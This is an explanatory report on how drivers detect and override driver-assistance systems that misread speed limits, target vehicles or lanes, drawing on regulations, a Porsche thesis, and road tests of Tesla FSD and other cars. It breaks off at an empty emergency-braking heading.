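# How drivers correct driver-assistance systems that misread the road, and what the corrections change

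## Driver-assistance systems and what it means for them to misread a situation

A driver-assistance system informs or warns the driver of a car, or controls part of the car's motion, while the driver stays responsible for the driving. About 60% of new vehicles worldwide have some such technology, according to *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback* (Schwager, 2026), a doctoral thesis written with Porsche. Before a system can warn or brake, it has to infer something about the road or the traffic, such as that the speed limit is 50, that a particular car is the one to follow, or that a sharp bend is coming. This inference is its situation output. A situation output that does not match the real road or traffic is a misclassification, whether the fault lies in the camera, the radar, the map or the software, and the driver has to notice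 and correct it.

### Three families, six levels

Schwager divides the systems into three families. Information and warning systems, such as traffic sign recognition, lane departure warning and blind spot monitoring, inform the driver through icons and sounds but do not control the car. Continuous systems, such as cruise control and lane centring, control the speed, the steering or both for long stretches, and the driver turns them on and off at will. Emergency systems, such as automatic emergency braking, run in the background and act briefly when they detect a hazard. A misclassification by an information system may put a wrong icon on the dashboard. A continuous system may hold the car at a wrong speed for minutes, and an emergency system may brake suddenly and finish before anyone could correct it. Continuous systems give the driver the most time to step in.

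Engineers grade the continuous systems from 0 to 5 on a scale defined by SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the driver does all the steering, accelerating and braking, with or without warnings. A Level 1 function handles either speed or steering and a Level 2 function handles both, but the driver has to watch the road and the function the whole time. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is active. A Level 3 driver may read a newspaper but must take over on request, a Level 4 driver may sleep, and a Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere. The scale excludes emergency braking because, as the previous edition explained, the intervention is momentary and does not change the driver's role (SAE International, 2018).

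For corrections, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. The driver is always responsible for the car's behaviour at Level 2, but the manufacturer is responsible at Level 3 while the system is active and within its conditions. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules for Level 2 systems, states that these systems assist but never replace the driver, so no responsibility passes to the car.

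Driver assistance is moving closer to automation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 UN delegates endorsed rules that let a Level 2 car overtake without the driver's confirmation and, on motorways, with the driver's hands off the wheel. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, objects that drivers stay fully liable while the system encourages inattention. Norway's representative similarly worried that the extensions may bring assistance too close to automation, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). A UN forum adopted separate global rules for fully autonomous systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

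Every function also has an operational design domain, which is the kinds of road, places, weather and traffic its makers designed it for. The domain of Porsche's InnoDrive, the Level 1 function that Schwager studied, is well-surfaced country roads and motorways, with or without a vehicle ahead. It excludes red traffic lights, giving way, overtaking and merging. If a car with InnoDrive active keeps driving towards a red light, the system is working as its designers intended, and the driver has to brake.

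The function often gives no sign that this moment has come. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* that low-level systems frequently do not detect that they have left their domain. For Level 2 systems, UNECE allows a manufacturer to declare a boundary that the system cannot detect, provided the manufacturer documents the boundary and justifies to the approval authority why this does not reduce safety.

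### From sensor to action

Four functions show how a reading of the road turns into something the car does.

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. The Porsche system uses radar and camera data to select a target vehicle, measures its distance and relative speed, and slows the car if the target is slower. Schwager and colleagues found four ways the system can get the target wrong. It can miss a vehicle, select the wrong one (such as a car standing at the roadside), keep one that has already turned off or changed lane, or lose one too early.

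Traffic sign recognition involves fewer steps. A camera behind the windscreen detects a sign, and software identifies it and displays an icon on the dashboard. Nothing else happens unless another function uses the result.

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), mandatory in new EU cars since July 2024, acts on the speed limit it detects. According to The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?*, the car usually compares the camera's reading with the limit stored in its map, chooses one, displays it and checks its own speed against it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) defines the "applicable speed limit" as the legal maximum for that road and category of vehicle, and the "perceived speed limit" as the value the system has obtained. A difference between the two is a misclassification. If the car exceeds the perceived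 limit, ISA either warns the driver or tries to hold the speed down, mainly by cutting engine power.

Predictive cruise control combines all of this. InnoDrive is one example (Schwager calls the type a predictive longitudinal driving function), and BMW and Mercedes-Benz sell very similar ones. It works out three speeds and drives at the lowest:

v = min(v_set, v_curve, v_follow)

Here v_set is the set speed, which equals the detected speed limit unless the driver has changed it; v_curve is the highest comfortable speed for the bend, turn or roundabout ahead; and v_follow is the speed that keeps a safe distance to the vehicle in front. The system gets the speed limit from the camera and from the map, using satellite positioning to locate the car. If the two limits differ, it uses the one from the camera.

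Because the system takes the lowest of the three values, another value may still hold the car back when one is too high, but neither of the others can raise one that is too low. A falsely low speed limit therefore slows the car unless a bend or another vehicle has already slowed it more.

### A 50 sign on an 80 road

Suppose a driver is using predictive cruise control on a country road with a limit of 80 km/h. A 50 sign stands just inside a side road, meant for traffic turning in, and the car's camera detects it from the main road. The map still lists the limit as 80, but the camera has priority, so the set speed (v_set) drops to 50, the dashboard shows 50, and the car begins to slow on an open road with traffic behind it.

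Manufacturers know about this error. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations*, a page of an owner's manual, warns that the display may show the limit from a sign that is near the driver's lane but doesn't apply to it, such as at an exit or where a side road meets the main road. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists signs between the main road and an exit road as a cause, along with signs attached to other vehicles.

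The camera correctly reads the sign as 50, but the system wrongly concludes that the limit applies to the road the vehicle is on. The ISA regulation draws the same distinction by counting a sign as applicable only if it applies to at least one lane of the vehicle's carriageway. Giving the camera priority over the map is still reasonable, because maps go out of date and may not show temporary limits at roadworks. But the rule that lets the system detect a real 50 limit at roadworks also makes it accept the 50 sign at the junction, which doesn't apply to the vehicle.

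A misclassification also differs from a failure. If ISA detects that dirt is covering the camera, it has to turn on a warning light. At the junction, no light comes on because nothing has broken.

The false 50 matters more the better the function is at obeying limits. With sign recognition alone, the driver sees a wrong icon. If the car has an ISA system that uses sound, the regulation requires an audible warning once the car has been at 130% or more of its perceived limit for three seconds, and a car that holds a steady 80 is at 160%. Under UNECE's rules, a Level 2 system has to lower its own maximum speed automatically when the limit it has determined falls below that maximum.

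### Why drivers step in

An intervention is any driver input that changes what an active system is doing, such as pressing the accelerator or changing the set speed. Schwager and colleagues distinguish three reasons for it: the car has left the function's design domain, the map or sensor data are wrong, or the driver would prefer the car to behave differently. Only the second reason involves a misclassification. Drivers may press either pedal for any of the three reasons.

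| Reason | With the accelerator | With the brake | Situation output wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the design domain | Overtaking, merging | Red light, giving way | No |
| Wrong input | False 50 at the junction; roadside car taken for the vehicle ahead | Vehicle ahead not detected | Yes |
| Preference | Faster through a roundabout | Slower into a bend | No |

The junction belongs in the middle row because predictive cruise control is meant for 80 km/h country roads, and Schwager and colleagues count corrections of wrong input as interventions within the domain. One could argue for the first row, since the manuals list side-road signs among the known limits of the technology, and UNECE's term "system boundaries" is wide enough to include any condition that impairs the system. The distinction matters in practice because better data would remove the need to correct a false 50 km/h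 limit, whereas stopping at red lights would take a new feature.

The reasons are much harder to tell apart afterwards. At the junction, the car's data would contain a detected limit of 50, a falling speed, a press on the accelerator and a rise back to 80. A driver who likes to do 80 through a real 50 zone would produce the same data, and so might one who accelerates to overtake a tractor just past the sign. Schwager and colleagues judged vehicle data alone too ambiguous for this, so they had 17 drivers speak their reasons into a phone on their commutes. Even when a driver had said that the limit was wrong, the recordings often did not show whether the map or the sign recognition was at fault. Whether the driver used a pedal or changed the set speed is a partial clue. In Schwager's data nobody changed the set speed to deal with a situation outside the function's domain, because its design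 calls for a pedal there. This does not separate wrong input from preference.

The driver can be mistaken too. A driver who has missed a new 50 sign on the main road will press the accelerator as confidently as one who correctly recognises that a 50 limit doesn't apply. An intervention is evidence that the driver and the system disagree, but finding out which was right requires checking the actual road.

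### Override, relabel, switch off

A driver who has noticed the false 50 can respond in three ways.

The quickest correction is to override the system, which replaces its action for a time without necessarily changing its classification. Cruise control makes this easy because it works by what Schwager calls traded control, in which either the driver or the function sets the acceleration at any one time. Lane centring is shared control, in which the driver and the motor apply force to the steering wheel together. When the driver presses the accelerator, InnoDrive goes passive and the car returns to 80. When the driver lets go, the function becomes active again, still with a set speed of 50, and the car slows down. Raising the set speed to 80 with the lever lasts longer, but only until the next limit, when the function discards the change. This doesn't change the classification either, because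 the system still classifies the limit as 50 and treats the higher speed as the driver's choice to exceed it by 30.

Relabeling means telling the system what an object or situation really is, for example that the limit is 80 or that a sign belongs to the side road. A driver does something similar when an ISA system has the wrong country and lets the driver select the right one. The selection corrects a fact about the situation and does not set a preferred speed. The regulation requires the system to keep the selection after a restart.

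Switching the function off ends the nuisance, but the driver also loses the correct readings. It is also the least informative correction, because a driver might do it after one misread sign or because they never wanted the function. With intelligent speed assistance (ISA), it is only temporary, because the system has to turn back on every time the driver starts the car.

None of these responses by itself changes what happens at the junction tomorrow. For that, a correction has to pass through a longer loop:

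1. The car displays its situation output or acts on it. The dashboard shows 50 and the car slows.
2. The driver compares this with the road and notices the mismatch, which requires looking up and being willing to doubt the display.
3. The driver overrides, relabels or switches off.
4. Software or an engineer works out the reason from the trace, from the driver's own words or from other cars at the same place.
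5. Something changes as a result: a map entry, the way the system weighs camera against map, or the speed it plans for that stretch.
6. At the next pass, the car shows 80 and keeps to it, or the driver has to start again.

According to Schwager, the commercial version of InnoDrive stops at the third step. Schwager's prototype, tested in a driving simulator, reaches the fifth, adjusting its planned speed based on the driver's interventions. A mistake at the fourth step can be hard for the driver to notice. If the software mistakes the accelerator press at the junction for a preference and learns to go faster there, this driver gets the right speed, but the detected limit remains 50 and the next driver's car will still brake for it.

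## What the car shows the driver, and how often it is wrong

A driver can correct a misclassification only after noticing it, through an icon, a sound, a push from the pedal, a picture on the central screen or the movement of the car. Each of these conveys only part of what the software has computed.

EU law requires every ISA system to communicate the perceived speed limit to the driver, usually by showing a small copy of the sign on the dashboard. The European Commission's definition of this function covers the value and an interface that communicates it, but doesn't mention where the value came from or how certain the reading was. At the junction with the false 50, the map still lists the limit as 80. If the dashboard shows only the 50, the driver can't tell from it that the camera and map values differ. Showing "camera 50, map 80" would give the driver a reason to look up at the road.

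The warning light gives the driver limited information. The regulation requires it for lasting faults but exempts temporary ones such as sun glare, so a low sun can blind the camera without the light coming on. Manufacturers may also use the same light to show that the driver has switched ISA off, so a lit symbol does not always indicate a fault.

Adaptive cruise control typically shows a small car symbol once it has found a vehicle to follow. On a simple display, the symbol doesn't show which vehicle ahead that is, so a driver may notice that the system has picked the wrong one only from the way the car brakes or accelerates.

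The Commission's regulation names several ways a car can respond to speeding. In a cascaded acoustic or cascaded vibrating warning, a visual signal comes first, and a sound or vibration follows if the driver keeps speeding. In haptic feedback, the accelerator pedal pushes back against the foot. In speed control, the car itself holds the speed down. A driver can notice a beep or a stiff pedal without looking at the dashboard, but either one means only that the car is going faster than the perceived limit. To find out whether that limit is right, the driver has to look at the icon and then at the road.

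Manufacturers have considerable freedom in how their cars alert the driver. Schwarzer, in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, compared several cars shortly before ISA became mandatory in 2024. The Hyundai Ioniq 6 gave a short beep every time the detected limit changed and several loud ones when the driver exceeded it, while a BMW iX2 and a VW ID.4 used gentler sounds. The beep for a changed limit can help drivers catch errors, because it draws attention to the icon just as a new reading, and possibly a new mistake, appears. Schwarzer, however, treats it as a nuisance.

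### Pictures of the surroundings

Some cars also draw the road users they have detected on a screen. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes, accelerates and follows a route under the driver's supervision. InsideEVs reported in 2021 that FSD version 9 showed occupants what the car was detecting in real time. Unlike an icon, this display lets the driver notice omissions. If a motorcycle is ahead but doesn't appear on the screen, the system has probably missed it.

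Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*, tested whether drivers learn from such a display. They randomly assigned 18 people aged 20 to 25 to two groups. Both groups used a driving simulator with a simulated Level 2 system that followed a leading car at 60 km/h. Software analysed the simulated view 15 times a second, and for one group a head-up display above the dashboard showed a box around every object the software recognised. The researchers set the software to recognise cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic pylons. The other group drove without the boxes, and neither group received details of the dangers to come.

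Each participant drove two runs. For most of each run, the hazards stayed in the neighbouring lane. They included a car pulling out of a side road, pylons closing the lane, and a motorcycle. Near the end, one hazard appeared in the participant's own lane, either a car pulling out or pylons that became visible when the leading car moved aside. The participant then had to brake, or steer around the pylons, to avoid a collision, and the researchers measured how long this took. Before the runs and after each one, participants also rated the same 18 statements, such as "The system can recognize motorcycle", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

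The groups did not differ on any statement at the start. After both runs they differed at the 5% level on six of the twelve about what the system could recognise or handle:

| Statement | p-value after both runs |
| --- | --- |
| Recognises motorcycles | 0.0004 |
| Works safely with motorcycles | 0.005 |
| Works safely with bicycles | 0.007 |
| Recognises bicycles | 0.015 |
| Recognises vehicles from side roads | 0.026 |
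| Recognises objects other than vehicles | 0.045 |

With 18 statements, chance would produce about one such difference. Only the difference in the top row remains significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons (0.05/18, or about 0.003), but six differences are hard to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the group with the boxes understood the system better. They found no difference on whether the system could cope with pylons or with cars pulling out suddenly, and suggest that the group without the boxes had learned this from the near-collisions. If so, some drivers learned from the display about weaknesses that had not yet endangered them.

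Time to intervene did not differ significantly between the groups for either hazard (p = 0.56 and 0.64), and some participants reported that they had been watching the head-up display when the hazard appeared. The groups also did not differ on any of the six statements about trust, which included whether it was fine to look away or use a phone. The simulated system was unusually easy to learn because it missed every motorcycle. Drivers would have no such simple rule for a real system that detects most motorcycles and misses a few.

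None of these boxes showed how certain the software was. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did display uncertainty, calculated from how much the snow reduced visibility. Seeing it helped drivers take over better.

Tesla has since moved away from showing detections. Version 15 of FSD, which reached the first drivers on 21 November 2026, introduced a display called Reality View. In its release notes, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026), Tesla calls it "a real-time generative driving visualization" that streams the view from a virtual camera above the car, so that drivers can see and control what FSD is planning. Tesla says it replaces "explicit model signals", presumably the separate outputs that locate each car and pedestrian. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) quotes Tesla's chief executive,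 Elon Musk, describing it as AI video generated in real time, without a game engine.

Reality View is better at showing what the car is about to do. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that a floating arrow now shows which roundabout exit the car will take, and a driver who sees it pointing to the wrong exit has time to act. But the picture lags behind the road by about one second, according to TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update*. At 80 km/h the car travels 22 metres in that time.

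With a generated image, the driver loses the ability to notice what the software has missed. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (2026) objects that such an image is no replacement for the old display of FSD's data, and reports that even Tesla owners are unsure which objects the car does and doesn't detect. With Yang and colleagues' boxes, a motorcycle without a box was one the software had missed. A video generator can draw a convincing motorcycle that the driving software takes no account of, or an empty stretch of road where something is standing. TechRadar thinks the main aim is to make drivers confident that the car perceives the world correctly, and a realistic picture may well do that even when the car's perception is wrong.

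However, Musk's remarks about the lag, as quoted by Teslarati, suggest that the generator uses features from Tesla's vision software. If so, the picture might also omit objects that the software misses. Giving Yang and colleagues' questionnaire to drivers with and without Reality View would be a good way to find out. The picture is a poor guide to speed limits in any case. Teslarati's reviewer found it hard to believe that a drone wasn't following the car until a sign came into view and made it obvious that the image was artificial.

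### Why the limit is wrong

Owner's manuals list the conditions in which speed limit recognition may fail, and Kia's list is long. Sorted by the step at which the error arises, most of it looks like this:

| Step | Conditions in Kia's manual |
| --- | --- |
| Seeing the sign | Dirt, rain, snow or fog; shadows or objects in front of it; a bent, distant or very high sign; sun glare; tunnel entrances; weak headlamps; driving too fast or too close to the vehicle ahead |
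| Reading the sign | Non-standard text or pictures; illuminated signs; minimum-speed signs; other numbers that resemble a limit |
| Deciding where it applies | Signs on a nearby road or beside an exit; several signs close together |
| Using the map | Map or GPS errors; new roads and roadworks; a poor connection to the map server; a driver who leaves the suggested route |

The false 50 at the junction belongs to the third step. So does an error described by Schwarzer, in which a car mistook a symbol on a truck trailer's tarpaulin for a speed limit.

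Illuminated signs are hard for cameras to read because their LEDs pulse too fast for the eye to notice, and a short exposure can catch some of them dark. Schwarzer's BMW iX2 read every sign correctly except one on an electronic motorway gantry, when the sun was low. The limits on these signs vary with traffic and weather, so the car cannot fall back on a stored map when it misreads one.

Some signs change the speed limit without showing a number. In much of Europe, the sign at the edge of a town lowers the limit, often to 50 km/h. The Commission's regulation calls this an implicit sign, a class that also includes struck-through numbers. The software has to recognise the sign and know the national rule behind it. According to Schwarzer, the 2024 Tesla Model Y did not recognise town signs. Limits that apply only at certain times are harder still, because the car has to combine a correctly read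 number with the hour and perhaps the school calendar. In an account of 100 days with FSD, the University of Queensland (2026) lists school zones among the places where the system struggled.

Maps should help with hidden and implicit signs, and the Commission regards a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art. But Schwarzer found that many cars received new map data only every year and a half, although Euro NCAP, the organisation that awards safety ratings to new cars, has given extra points since 2023 for updates at least every three months. After a speed limit changes, a car updated every 18 months can keep showing the old limit until the following year unless its camera reads the new sign.

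Some errors come from the road signs themselves. The Commission lists missing, vandalised and misplaced signs among the causes of ambiguity, and encourages member states to place signs correctly. It calls ISA a "best-effort" technology and does not require a system to interpret signs better than an average human driver could. Drivers may not know about these limits. Yang and colleagues cite research in which about 40% of vehicle users had not read the owner's manual and the rest had read only half of it.

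### Two ways to count the errors

In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles for insurers, published measurements of how often cars display the correct speed limit. Its testers drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 over just more than 4,500 miles of varied roads in a little over three weeks, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. They scored each car on the share of the distance for which it displayed the correct limit, and on the share of limit changes it displayed correctly. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that delays of up to two seconds did not count as errors.

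| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes | Errors per 40 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | about 10 |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about 7 |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | about 4 |

The same drive can score very differently by distance and by event. Suppose a car covers 100 km on which the speed limit changes 40 times, and it misses 10 of the changes, showing the old limit for 0.9 km each time. It scores 91% by distance because it is wrong for 9 km, and 75% by event because it catches 30 of the 40 changes. These are almost exactly the MG's figures.

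In general, if a car misses m of n changes on a drive of length L and stays wrong for an average distance d each time, then

accuracy by distance = 1 − (m × d) / L

accuracy by event = 1 − m / n

Long stretches where the speed limit doesn't change raise the distance score but not the event score. On a motorway, for example, a car can be correct for 50 km by displaying the same limit throughout.

The event score is closer to the driver's experience, because drivers most need the icon, and are most likely to look at it, when the limit changes. But the distance score helps show how long errors last. If every wrong kilometre followed a missed change, dividing the share of wrong distance by the share of missed changes gives the average length of an error as a fraction of the average distance between changes. That fraction is about a third for the MG, a sixth for the BMW and roughly an eighth for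 the Tesla. So the MG made more errors and took longer to recover from them, while the Tesla made more errors than the BMW but recovered a little sooner.

That assumption does not always hold. At the junction where the display wrongly shows 50, the real limit stays at 80 throughout. A test that scores the display only when the real limit changes would miss this error, but the distance score would include it.

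Neither score measures how far off the reading is. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's principal engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla's wrong limits were usually 10 mph too high or too low, but the BMW's were much further out. All three cars also displayed limits that do not legally exist in the United Kingdom, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. If adaptive cruise control is linked to the reading, such a value can make the car brake or accelerate hard. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports Al-Ani's proposal that software filter out any value that is not a recognised limit in the country. The filter would be easy to add and would remove the most alarming errors, but it would not catch a 50 mph limit that belongs to a side road.

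All three cars met the EU approval threshold as Thatcham and the motoring press describe it. An ISA system has to show the correct limit for at least 90% of a test drive of about 250 miles, and show a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. The MG beat the 90% requirement by 1.3 percentage points, but got one change of limit in four wrong. Thatcham wants regulators to also score how often systems get these changes right, and Al-Ani suggests a minimum of 90%, which only the BMW would have reached.

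An ETSC presentation on the draft EU regulation lists a threshold for scoring by event, 90% of the occasions on which the car passes a sign, alongside one of 90% of the distance driven. Both applied only to undamaged, uncovered signs that met national standards for design, size and position. ETSC warned that the real detection rate could be much lower than 90%. Thatcham's cars encountered the full range of signs on British roads, including bent and overgrown ones, so part of the gap between approval results and experience on the road may come from which signs are included, as well as from how the results are scored.

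Three cars on British roads cannot represent the whole market. According to Autocar, Thatcham considers their systems representative of 10% of those in new cars. Still, Schwarzer found the same order of makes in other models two years earlier. The BMW iX2 was nearly faultless, while the MG4 misread limits so often that the testers had to switch the function off. Existing safety ratings do not show this difference. Euro NCAP had judged the speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which it grouped with the i5. It is now introducing road tests of around 1,200 miles per car, up from 60 miles, in at least three European countries.

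### A sign read correctly and then ignored

The Thatcham test examined the speed limit shown on the dashboard. A Belgian test of Tesla's FSD also examined how the car responded to that limit. Johanna.be, a non-profit that advocates for pedestrians and cyclists, published the results in September and summarises them in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* gives the fullest account of the test's design. The testers drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km in dry weather between 20 and 22 July. In the main part, they made 59 runs over 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels region. They used FSD's standard mode and switched off the settings that let the car exceed the detected limit.

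FSD exceeded 30 km/h on 16 of the 29 stretches. Its top speed on those 16 averaged 44 km/h, according to Auto.cz. Several press reports instead give 44 km/h as the car's average speed, which would be a more serious finding.

The display showed the wrong limit on about 90% of the stretches, more often than the car drove at the wrong speed. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* recounts that in many cases the screen briefly showed the 30 that the car had just read from the sign. A few seconds later it showed 50 as the limit, although the car had passed no other sign, and the car set its speed to match. The ordinary sign recognition in a Citroën C3 displayed the correct limit on the same stretches every time, so the signs were legible.

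Unlike at the junction, where the system accepts a sign it should reject, FSD appears to have discarded a valid speed-limit sign in Brussels, perhaps in favour of a map entry or a default limit for built-up areas. Under the Commission's regulation, a real sign with a number should always take precedence over any other information in the car.

A falsely high limit is also harder for the driver to notice than a falsely low one. When the car slows to 50 on an open 80 road, the driver feels it, and drivers behind may object. But a driver in a 30 zone who sees a speed of 44 beside a limit of 50 on the screen finds nothing to correct, unless they remember the sign. The group's full report, quoted in Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), compares the display to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit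 is 50. The screen did show the 30 for a few seconds, but only someone looking at it then could have seen where the system had gone wrong.

The system also seems to estimate how reliable its speed-limit readings are. Auto.cz reports that the Czech transport ministry raised questions about an FSD function that can adapt the maximum speed to surrounding traffic when confidence in the detected limit is low. A driver who sees a plain 50 on the screen cannot tell whether confidence in that limit is high or low.

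Johanna.be found similar problems on other low-speed streets. FSD exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12 residential zones. It did not display the correct limit on any of six cycle streets, and it tried to overtake cyclists there, which Belgian law forbids. The group also found the car generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists.

This test cannot establish an error rate for FSD in general, because it used one car with one version of the software, on streets that a campaigning group chose for their low limits. The narrower finding about the display still holds, because the same screen showed both the correct reading and the wrong limit, and a cheaper car got the same signs right.

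Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to Claims Journal. RDW, the Dutch authority that first approved FSD in Europe, said it would consider the report as part of its monitoring. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" and said the driver remains fully responsible. Earlier that month, Tesla had published data from more than 100 million kilometres in five European countries, showing 4.1 times fewer collisions than in manually driven Teslas. It had also said that FSD matches the speed of surrounding traffic, which could be consistent with Johanna.be's results if other traffic in Brussels also drives at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

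Johanna.be tested version 14 of FSD. The release notes for version 15 list better detection of road signs and better handling of speed limits and school zones, but give no figures.

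## Overriding the car with pedals, lever, steering wheel and switches

A driver can override the car with a pedal, the lever, the steering wheel or a switch. The choice determines how long the correction lasts and whether the driver has to turn the assistance back on afterwards.

### The pedals and the lever

Porsche's InnoDrive goes passive while the driver accelerates and becomes active again afterwards. Schwager's thesis describes a third state, standby, in which the function does nothing until the driver resumes it with a lever on the steering column.

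| Control | Effect on InnoDrive | How long the effect lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator, pressed harder than the function would accelerate | Active to passive | Until the driver releases the pedal |
| Brake | Active to standby | Until the driver resumes with the lever |
| Cancel, on the lever | Active to standby, without braking | Until the driver resumes with the lever |
| Set speed, on the lever | Stays active at the new speed | Until the next speed limit |

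An unwanted slowdown is therefore easier to correct than a failure to slow down. InnoDrive resumes by itself after the driver presses the accelerator, but if it misses a slow car ahead, the driver has to brake and then reactivate it. The difference makes sense, because a function that resumed by itself after braking could accelerate towards whatever the driver had braked for.

When a false limit lasts several kilometres, raising the set speed with the lever works better than pressing the accelerator, because the driver doesn't have to keep a foot on the pedal until the next sign. With the set speed at 80 km/h, the car holds that speed and still slows for bends and for vehicles ahead.

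UNECE's rules for Level 2 systems distinguish between braking and accelerating in much the same way as InnoDrive, which is a Level 1 function. The driver must be able to override or deactivate the system safely at any time. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the system must stop controlling the speed and may not resume without a separate action by the driver. If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver's input overrides it, but the system then resumes "on the basis of the current maximum speed", which at the junction is still the false 50.

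Under the same rules, a manufacturer may let the driver confirm or reject a change in the maximum speed before the car carries it out. The driver at the junction could then reject the 50 limit, and the car would never slow down. But a driver who has to confirm every change may soon do it without looking at the sign.

UNECE also prohibits a default offset, meaning a stored instruction to drive, say, 5 km/h above every limit. The driver can still choose a speed above the limit, but has to choose it again after a lower limit resets it. If the driver has chosen a speed below the limit, the car has to keep to it when the limit rises. For example, a car set to 70 km/h on an 80 km/h road has to stay at 70 when the limit rises to 100.

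### Pressing through the speed limit, or switching it off

ISA works differently, because the driver's foot is usually already on the accelerator. Under the European Commission's regulation, the version that holds the speed down must let the driver override it with a deliberate action, such as pressing the pedal harder or deeper. The manufacturer may not make flooring the pedal the only way to override it, although a driver may choose that stricter setting.

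After an override, the speed control stays suspended until the car slows to the perceived limit or below, the driver takes their foot completely off the accelerator for more than six seconds, or the perceived limit falls again. A driver who has used the accelerator to override a false limit of 50 can therefore ease off briefly for a bend without the control returning, as long as the car stays above 50.

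If the system only warns, the driver can keep driving. The sound may last at most five seconds. The pedal may vibrate or stiffen for up to 12 seconds if it follows a visual warning, and for up to 20 if it gives the only warning. The warning can start again if the car drops below the perceived limit and then exceeds it again, or if the limit falls. At the junction, a driver whose system misread the limit as 50 would hear up to five seconds of noise on each pass.

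The driver can also switch off ISA completely, or only its warnings or speed control. Manufacturers may add a button that silences a single warning, or a setting that turns off the sound but keeps the visual warning. Switching ISA back on must not take more steps than switching it off. ISA turns itself back on each time the car starts, though this may depend on whether the driver's door has been opened. According to Rzeczpospolita, a Polish newspaper, drivers of some cars have to go through an on-screen menu every time they want to switch it off.

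The newspaper also reports a survey of more than 1,500 drivers that Which?, a British consumer organisation, published in March 2025. Among drivers whose cars had a speed assistant, 46% switched it off at least sometimes, a higher share than for any of the other four systems in the survey. Most of those who switched it off said they didn't need it. Which? also pointed to misread signs and outdated maps, but if the drivers' answers are right, they switch the assistant off more often because they don't want it than because it gets the speed limit wrong.

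UNECE requires Level 2 systems to be off after every engine start, except automatic restarts such as those at traffic lights, and only a deliberate action by the driver may turn them on. Each trip therefore begins with ISA on and Level 2 assistance off, whatever the driver chose on the previous trip.

### The steering wheel

Lane centring is harder to override cleanly, because the driver and a motor turn the same wheel. If the camera mistakes an old line at roadworks for the edge of the lane, the motor steers towards the wrong path while the driver steers the other way.

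Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura, in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, explain how most cars deal with this conflict. The three work for JTEKT, a Japanese supplier of steering systems. In simplified form, the motor's torque (its turning force) is the sum of two parts:

motor torque = power-steering assistance + K × lane-centring torque

The steering assistance has two parts. The first amplifies what the driver does, as in any car with power steering. The second pulls the wheel towards the angle that the lane-centring software has calculated, with a strength set by the weight K. A higher K keeps the car closer to its planned path but makes it harder for the driver to steer.

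Most Level 2 cars vary how much steering control the driver and the software each have, instead of keeping a fixed split. A sensor in the steering column measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel, and above a threshold the software shifts control to the driver. If the threshold is low, a hand resting on the wheel can interrupt the assistance by accident, but if it is high, the driver has to push against the steering motor first, which delays the correction when the car's path is wrong.

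UNECE limits the force a driver needs to override the steering to 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up 5 kg. On a wheel 38 cm across (radius 0.19 m), this is a torque of 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 newton metres. The system may stay on during small corrections, such as steering around a pothole.

Fuchs and colleagues suspect that this switching between car and driver contributes to misuse because it makes drivers think the automation can replace them. Their alternative adds steering angles instead of torques. The software converts the driver's push on the wheel into a change in the target angle, and the motor steers to the combined target. The driver can shift the car within its lane without crossing a threshold, and the assistance continues.

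They combined this with a lane-centring function that helps only while the driver is applying force, and tested it with six people on a straight kilometre of road at 50 km/h. They measured involvement by multiplying the driver's torque by the speed at which the wheel turned. The drivers put in less physical effort than in manual driving but more than with conventional lane centring, where they did almost nothing. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that engagement is broader than physical contact with the wheel. The test also could not show whether drivers would correct a wrong path any sooner, because the road was straight and the system made no errors.

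The rules on steering are also changing. The United Nations (2025) circulated amendments to the Level 2 regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an April proposal under which cars would not have to ask drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. Drivers with their hands off the wheel have to reach for it before they can apply enough torque to override the system.

### Emergency braking

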